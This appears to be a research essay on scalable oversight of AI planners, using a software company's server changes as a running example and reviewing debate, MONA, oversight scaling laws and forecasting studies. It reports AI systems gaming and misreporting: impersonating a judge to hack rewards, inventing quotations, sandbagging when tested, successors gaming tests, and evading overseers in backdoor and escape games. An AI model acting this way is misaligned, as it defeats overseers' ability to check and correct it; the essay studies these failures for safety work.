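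These peaks understate what the critic contributed. Without it, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less and less as training went on, and accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. The model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points because a company that can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

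In early trials, the critics learned to win almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer arguments, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. With an even weaker judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the other side of misreading the problem. Adding a reply from the model that wrote the solution largely made up for the weaker judge.

Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2026) separates judging from reporting. When the researchers rewarded the critic for verdicts that matched the correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When the reward depended on convincing the fixed judge of the truth, the critic improved only slowly. So it could learn to judge, and most of its difficulty was in convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change for the critic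 to learn from them. In a company with the same problem, making the supervisor model better at judging plans would help much less than finding out why the engineers don't believe it.

Training the debaters can also help the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a gain of 4 percentage points.

### Changing only the feedback rule

In their MONA experiments, Farquhar and colleagues kept the planner and the task the same and changed only the feedback rule, replacing later rewards with the overseer's advance approval.

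In the programming experiment, the model did better on hidden tests under the new rule. Its poor solutions under the ordinary rule therefore came from what training had rewarded rather than from a lack of ability, since the same model learned to write better ones from the same ratings. If the new rule had not helped, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the model might have lacked the ability or the overseer's estimates might have been poor.

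Farquhar and colleagues consider the single-step hacks that remain possible under MONA easier to address, but whether they are depends on the overseer's estimates. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaces the overseer's exact approval with learned classifiers in one of the simulated environments. It reports a trade-off between safety and capability, which is a useful warning for a company whose approval comes from engineers or from a model that imitates them.

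### From an observation to the next test

The same observation can have several causes, so each one calls for a further test.

| Observation | Failure it points to | Rival explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even the best of many samples is far below the best known plan | Proposal failure | The prompt or tools are poor, or N is too small | Improve the elicitation and draw more samples |
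| The samples include a good plan, but the model picks a worse one | Capability failure | The model can judge plans but nobody asked it well, or training favoured reassuring verdicts | Fine-tune it on plans with known results and test it on new ones |
| The model picks well, but the overseer with help picks badly | Evaluation failure, perhaps from unreported knowledge | The answers contained the warning, and the overseer overlooked or distrusted it | Give the same answers to a more experienced overseer |
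| The overseer chooses worse with help than without it | Evaluation failure, from misleading help | Chance, or less time to read the plan itself | Repeat with new overseers, more time and help of known accuracy |
| Ratings rise during training while the reference value falls | Evaluation failure that training exploits | The training has damaged the model's abilities | Retrain from the same starting point with the reference value as the reward |

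The software company's outage doesn't fit any of these rows yet, because the company has one bad plan and doesn't know what else the planner would have proposed. It should first sample other changes for the same request and run them all on the test servers.

### What can go wrong with the experiments

All of these tests rely on the reference value. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-generated labels of right and wrong answers were often mistaken, and that the researchers abandoned three datasets because of poor quality. Elasky and colleagues found a similar problem in a set of programming problems, where the debates revealed that some tests didn't match the written instructions. A planner that followed the instructions could fail such a test, and the experimenters would record a proposal failure.

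Random measurement errors also inflate the judgement gap, because the sample with the highest reading is often just the one with the luckiest error. Suppose four server changes are all worth 60, but each run on the test servers gives a reading anywhere from 50 to 70 with equal chance. The highest of the four readings averages 66 and the model's pick averages 60, so the company would see an average judgement gap of 6 even though the changes are equally good. Running the apparent winner again and using only the new reading removes this bias.

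Repetition doesn't help with an effect that the reference value always leaves out, such as what empty caches do to the database. Results from real use can reveal the omission, but only for plans that someone was willing to try.

A planner may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it takes more care in tests than in real use, every gap may look smaller than it is. If it deliberately does badly in tests, a proposal or judgement gap may look like inability. In the debate that Conjecture published, Christiano suggested directly testing whether a model can tell constructed cases from real ones when a method depends on it being unable to. The company could mix old requests from its engineers with requests written for the experiment, and ask the model to sort them.

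If the planner can sort tests from real requests accurately, that would weaken the evidence from the tests, though it wouldn't prove that the planner acts on the difference. Poor accuracy is only mildly reassuring, since the planner might recognise a test without saying so. A better experiment would be to run the planner on real requests without carrying out its proposals, and compare the results with those from the tests.

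Christiano also worried that experiments with deliberately weak overseers could be misleading. Language models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of implicit supervision, such as corrections, reviews and examples of what competent people approve of. A model may therefore behave well under a weak overseer because it has already absorbed human standards, not because the oversight method works. The method could then pass every test with weak overseers but fail once the planner's abilities exceed what people can judge.

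The server experiment could run into this problem. Suppose the company trains a planner on an intern's ratings and the planner still writes excellent changes. The ratings may have taught it to do so, or it may have learned good practice from public code and learned little from the ratings. Training a second copy with the ratings shuffled at random among the changes would help separate these explanations. If both copies do equally well, the intern's ratings made no difference that the experiment can detect.

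Kenton and colleagues (2026) tried a mild version of a harder test by instructing the model to give wrong answers. Training with the judge's rewards overcame the instruction, and accuracy peaked at a similar level to before. But the model could still solve the problems and only had to stop following a prompt, which is probably much easier than unlearning a disposition acquired in training.

Christiano wanted experiments with weak overseers because they can show a model exploiting its supervision before the model is dangerous. A failure under a weak overseer is evidence that a method can fail. Success is harder to interpret unless the experimenters can show that the model hadn't already learned from human writing how to do the task and what people would approve of.

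## Whether evaluation keeps up as plans grow longer and harder

The software company can run a server change on its test servers and see within hours whether it works, but it can't do that with a plan that takes years. Suppose the planner proposes to rebuild the whole routing system over three years, scrapping the old servers along the way. If the new system fails under some rare load, the company will have nothing to go back to. A review process could do well in every experiment on short plans and still approve this one.

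### A planner that learns to look years ahead

Alfour put this worry to Christiano as a thought experiment, which appears in the transcript that Conjecture published:

1. The human and the supervisor model together can judge plans up to one day ahead.
2. The planner learns to avoid plans that go badly within a day, or even a week.
3. The planner gains a new ability and can now plan years ahead.
4. It recommends a plan whose bad effects are years away.
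5. The human and the supervisor model approve the plan, and disaster follows.

Christiano thought the story was too vague to refute, because it depends on the third step, where the planner gains an ability with no explanation of how. Alfour asked how the overseers could get better at judging long plans without carrying any out, and Christiano asked in return how the planner could get better at making them under the same constraint.

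Alfour suggested a mechanism in which developers train the planner on increasingly hard real tasks until it has learned enough rules of thumb to discover new ones itself. For example, it might search the internet for teaching techniques and try ten, of which only the last works. Christiano replied that the supervisor model could use the same technique to understand plans.

His demand for a mechanism that helps only the planner is fair, but one online conversation that produced no good answer is weak evidence that none exists.

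Christiano also required less of the supervisor model than the thought experiment suggests. He told Alfour he was worried that an AI system would deliberately use whatever abilities it had to disempower people, not about whether it was well calibrated about catastrophic plans. To prevent that, the supervisor model needs to predict only what the planner predicts. If neither predicts that the new routing system will fail in its third year, the failure is much like an honest mistake by human engineers. But if the planner does predict it and the engineers never find out, a planner with aims of its own could exploit their ignorance.

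### Where the planner could pull ahead

The missing mechanism might be the lack of feedback on long-run effects. The planner soon gets feedback on whether people approve of its three-year plans, but neither it nor the supervisor model gets feedback on what those plans do in the third year. This kind of practice makes the planner better at winning approval, but not at bringing about particular effects three years later. To get better at that, it would need another source of knowledge, such as records of past rebuilds or careful step-by-step reasoning, and the supervisor model could use the same source. So a lack of feedback makes careless long plans more likely to pass, but it doesn't explain how a planner could predict a disaster that its supervisor model can't.

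Optimisation against the evaluator is a better candidate, because it gives the planner an advantage even when the two understand the world equally well. Suppose 2% of a planner's three-year plans have a serious hidden flaw, and these plans get the highest ratings because the shortcut that causes the flaw also makes them look cheaper. A company that takes the highest-rated of a hundred plans will then get a flawed one about 87% of the time. Training on ratings favours flawed plans in a similar way, over many thousands of plans.

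The usual remedy is to find the flawed plans that the supervisor model approved and retrain it on them. For server changes, this might take a few months. For three-year plans, the company has to wait three years to learn which ones were flawed, and by then it will be using a different planner. A critic trained to find flaws would help sooner, but only with flaws that someone can confirm without waiting for the plan's outcome.

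The third candidate is reasoning that happens in outside tools. Alfour expected planners to rely more and more on notes, programs and other systems, until the planner's own network did only a small part of the thinking. Christiano replied that the supervisor model sees everything the planner gets back from its tools. But he agreed that a network with even a pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that it can't do alone, and that such a system could, in principle, deliberately disempower everyone "without having any kind of internal representation of that fact". Alfour added that, as far as the network was concerned, this could also happen by accident.

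This concession matters because a supervisor model could predict everything that the planner's network predicts and still miss a danger that exists only in the planner's notes and scripts. At the company, one script might retire old servers and another might shift traffic. Each would be sensible on its own, but together they might cause the lock-up, even if no part of the network ever represented the combination.

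The company could test this by giving the supervisor model the same notes, scripts and computing time that the planner used. If the supervisor then predicts the lock-up, it previously lacked access to the reasoning, not the ability to follow it. The test gets expensive if the planner spent a month of computing time on the plan, and a company that skips it to save money gives the planner a real advantage. The test also depends on knowing where the planner keeps its information. Alfour worried that a deployed system might start storing information in a new way without anyone noticing, perhaps not even the system itself.

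### Training on easy problems and judging hard ones

Nobody can run Alfour's thought experiment at full scale, but researchers have studied a smaller version in which the problems get harder instead of longer. They train a model on problems that people can grade, then test it on harder ones.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, did this for evaluators as well as for the models that write solutions. They used competition maths problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. They trained an evaluator to score the steps of solutions to easy problems, then used its scores to train a 7-billion-parameter model on problems of every level, without giving that model any correct answers to the hard ones.

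| Training of the solution-writing model | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| The same, then rewards for correct answers to easy problems | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| The same, then rewards on all problems, with the evaluator's scores | 45.4% | 14.9% |

The score in the last row is 17.2 percentage points higher than in the first on easy problems, but only 2.7 points higher on hard ones. Judging by the percentages, the test set has about 260 hard problems, so the model solved roughly seven more of them. Rewards on easy problems alone had already produced about five of those seven. On a second set of training data, the best methods raised the score on hard problems from 14.9% to 16.0%, while another method that trained on all the problems lowered it to 10.7%.

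The evaluator was more useful for choosing among finished solutions. Sun and colleagues found that weighting each solution's vote by the evaluator's score worked better than a simple majority vote, and by a wider margin on harder problems. They concluded that evaluators generalize from easy problems to hard ones better than the models that write the solutions. In a programming test, an evaluator trained only on introductory problems chose the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7%.

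However, choosing the single highest-scoring solution worked less well than the weighted vote. Sun and colleagues (2024) suspect that this method over-optimised the evaluator's score and so picked some solutions that the evaluator had overrated. A company that always carries out the highest-rated plan is using this riskier method.

Other studies of solution writing disagree about how well training on easy problems prepares models for hard ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), models trained on easy chess puzzles did worse on hard puzzles than models trained on the full range. By contrast, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that training on easy data recovers 70% to 100% of the improvement from training on hard data. For example, if hard data would raise a model from 40% to 80%, easy data would raise it to between 68% and 80%. The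 share recovered may start to fall when the difference in difficulty gets large enough. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) calls the question an ongoing debate and points out that many earlier studies divided problems only into easy and hard.

These results give Christiano some support, since an evaluator trained on easy problems was still useful on harder ones. But the models in the maths experiments had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, so training on easy problems may have brought out skills they already had. A three-year plan also depends on things that haven't happened yet, such as how much traffic the company's customers will send in the third year, whereas a hard maths problem contains everything needed to solve it.

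### Overseers that are weaker than what they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. From the results, they gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

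1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins one time in eleven.

They then compared these ratings with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher on Chatbot Arena than the first overseer. The estimates allow for intermediate overseers where those would help.

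| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games only because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

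The slopes are more encouraging. In every game except Backdoor Code, extra general ability improved a model's rating as an overseer more than its rating as an opponent, which is roughly what Christiano would expect if the same abilities help both sides. Backdoor Code, the game closest to reviewing a server change, showed the opposite. But stronger models improved as opponents there because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Overseers found those working backdoors about as easily as ones from weaker models.

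The 400-point gap applies to a company that uses an older model as the judge because it doesn't trust its best model to judge itself. It may also apply to the engineers. It doesn't apply to the supervisor model in Christiano's story, which shares a network with the planner. Engels and colleagues also had to tell the models to misbehave, and none of the games tests whether an overseer can predict the real effects of a long plan. The wargame covers only five simulated months, and another language model decides what happens in them.

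### Predicting which research ideas will work

A more direct way to study foresight is to ask for predictions that can later be checked against what happens. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, described pairs of AI research ideas and asked which idea in each pair would do better on a set of benchmarks. The company's engineers face a similar question when they choose between two server changes.

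The researchers took ideas and results from published papers. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and tested it on another 1,585. Each test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. The model could search for earlier papers. If it changed its pick when the two ideas swapped places, the answer counted as wrong.

GPT-4.1 got about 52% right without the extra training, about the same as other leading models of the time, and 77% with it. On a harder set of 45 pairs about language models, the trained system picked the winner in 29, while five experts deciding by majority vote picked it in 22, slightly worse than guessing.

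This is good evidence that a model can learn foresight it doesn't show when simply asked. However, the training worked because thousands of past comparisons had known results. The company could collect a similar set for server changes, but no one has thousands of finished three-year plans of one kind. Most of the plans that do exist predate the technology they would have to cover.

The system was also less accurate in cases that a planner would have reason to exploit. Wen and colleagues used a language model to suggest features that might sway the system's predictions, then checked each one. The system was right 80.6% of the time when the winning idea was more focused on a specific domain than the losing one, but only 62.0% of the time otherwise. A model trained to propose ideas that the system rates highly could learn to make them sound more specialised. The researchers suggest using the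 system as a reward for training idea-writing models, but they didn't test how this would affect the system's accuracy.

They tested the forecaster on 33 unpublished comparisons between a new idea and an existing method. About half of the new ideas came from an AI system, and experts had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. The forecaster got 21 comparisons right, and coin flips would do at least as well about 8% of the time. So the evidence is weakest for new, unpublished ideas, which are the ones a planner would propose.

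Accurate forecasts may also come without useful reasons. Training GPT-4.1 on the bare results raised its accuracy to 77%, but training it on reasoning it had written itself left it at 48%. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) had more success with explanations in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. Their 8-billion-parameter model chose the better idea 77.1% of the time when it gave only a verdict and 71.35% when it also gave its reasoning. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training. But when they first tried reinforcement learning alone, the model consistently hacked the reward and left its reasoning incomplete.

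Mule and colleagues split ideas from the same years between training and testing, so their main result is weaker evidence of foresight than the earlier study's. Still, the loss of about six points is a problem for an overseer. If the supervisor model can explain its forecasts only by making them less accurate, engineers have to give up some accuracy to get forecasts they can check.

### Short-run forecasts and multi-year plans

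AI systems have also become good at predicting public events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals, in points per question |
|---|---|
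| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the summer round, the team of ten professionals led the team of ten bots by a margin far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The choice of bots mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Four of the professionals beat every individual bot. ForecastBench, a separate comparison, reports that AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

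For the software company, this makes it less plausible that a current model can't forecast what a server change will do over the next few months. It is much weaker evidence about a three-year rebuild. According to Metaculus, the spring tournament's 297 scored questions were about events between January and May 2026, so none required forecasting even five months ahead.

Longer forecasts have more time to go wrong. Suppose each quarter has a 5% chance of bringing a development that makes a forecast useless, such as a new kind of traffic or a change of supplier. The chance that no such development occurs is 95% for a one-quarter forecast, but only about 54% for a three-year forecast.

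Finding out how good the forecasts are also takes much longer. A company needs about 300 outcomes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that plans of some kind fail less than 1% of the time. It might collect the outcomes of 300 server changes in a few months, but no company will finish 300 three-year rebuilds. Simulations can supply some of the missing outcomes, as in the experiments with hindsight feedback, but only for effects that the simulator includes.

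Tournament questions differ from plans in other ways too. Forecasters are given their questions, while an overseer has to think to ask about maintenance days. Forecasts don't affect how most public events turn out, but a forecast about a plan helps decide whether it goes ahead, and nobody sees what a rejected plan would have done. Tournaments also don't normally include an opponent who gains when forecasters are wrong, whereas training rewards a planner for any flaw its evaluators fail to foresee.

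### A planner that builds its successor

The hardest plan to judge is one in which the planner hands its work to a more capable system. Alfour worried mainly that the planner would gradually become part of something larger that nobody had aligned. Christiano described a simpler case in which the planner writes a successor that takes over its job. He hoped that the planner would then align the successor, much as people had tried to align the planner. The planner might try and still fail, either because the problem was too hard for anyone or because the planner was especially bad at that kind of work.

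Christiano objected that an argument of this form only postpones explaining why alignment is hard. The argument is that aligning the first AI system is hard because that system will build a second one, which will be hard to align. If the second is hard to align only because it will build a third, nobody has yet explained what makes any of them hard. Anyone making the argument eventually has to identify a difficulty that doesn't depend on the next system in the chain.

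Alfour answered that as the system gets bigger, people see less of the thinking that matters, so their evaluations miss more. He compared this to human history, in which language, writing and computers have led people further from maximising their number of descendants, which is what evolution selected for. Christiano replied that people had never cared about maximising descendants, so the change doesn't show that they strayed from their own goals.

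Christiano preferred to compare the situation to people worrying, before the invention of writing, about how writing would change human values, when their descendants would have a long time to deal with it. Alfour pointed out that AI systems learn and act much faster. Christiano answered that the solutions would come faster too, so Alfour had to show that AI systems would change in ways they were trying to avoid without getting similarly better at avoiding those changes. Alfour agreed that his argument was heading there, but they moved on to other topics.

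The charge of buck-passing applies to an argument that only ever points to the next system, but not to one in which every handover carries its own risk. If each handover has a 5% chance of going badly wrong and there is no way to recover, the chance that all of them go well falls below one half after 14 handovers, even though none was especially hard.

Engels and colleagues analysed such chains, which they call nested oversight. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

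Whether dividing a large gap into smaller steps helps depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. Suppose the total gap is 400 points and a model's rating in either role rises by one point for each point of general ability.

| Between equally capable models | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side has an advantage | 9% | 24% × 24% ≈ 6% |
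| The overseer has a 400-point advantage | 50% | 76% × 76% ≈ 58% |

Using each model to oversee a more capable successor makes sense only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight when the two models are equally capable. This approach also assumes that a model that passes the check is trustworthy enough to check the next one. A hidden flaw that every overseer in the chain tends to miss would break that assumption.

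Christiano's three questions apply to a successor planner just as they do to a server change. Suppose the company's planner proposes replacing itself with a new planner that scores higher on every test, but the new planner turns out to have been gaming the tests.

The evaluations may have missed this. Perhaps the old planner's network represented the signs of gaming but nobody found out, or the signs were in a training log that the engineers had no time to read. If the old planner couldn't have detected the gaming no matter how anyone asked, it was a capability failure. That is especially likely here because judging a more capable system is harder than judging a server change, and the old planner has probably had little practice. Another possibility is that the old planner never proposed a safer handover, such as running both planners side by side for six months, either because it couldn't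 design one or because its training had rewarded fast results.

The company could test its review process before the real handover by training several small successors, deliberately teaching some of them to game their tests, and checking whether the old planner and the engineers can tell which ones. This would give it a baseline for how well the process detects gaming, but only for the kinds of gaming the experimenters thought to include.

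### Leaving alignment to AI systems

Christiano told Alfour that aligning much more powerful future systems was mainly a job for the AI systems that people build first. People would need to align those first systems well enough to trust them with the work. He argued that developers could train AI systems directly to do alignment research. If the systems spend 10% of their time on alignment, alignment is 10% of what their training optimises. But the training can only be as good as people's ability to tell good alignment research from bad.

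Some of this research has a clear measure of success. If an AI system proposes a method for detecting planted flaws in code, researchers can plant some flaws and count how many the method finds. The best-of-N comparisons and forecasting tests would work here, because someone can eventually learn which proposal was better. Other research consists of arguments that a planner will still be safe once it is more capable than anyone who can check it. No experiment today can supply the reference value for such an argument, and if reviewers reward the arguments they find most convincing, training may make the AI system more persuasive without improving its research.

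In his news for November in *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Researchers could test whether such a model lacks the skill or doesn't fully use it by comparing its safety research with its equally difficult research on other subjects.

By November 2026, Christiano no longer expected to have much time for such work. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano wants developers to pause algorithmic progress at the frontier until their security and alignment work is ready for it.

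According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders, the systems that score a model's work during training, will help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves while progress is at its fastest, when people will have the least time to check their answers.
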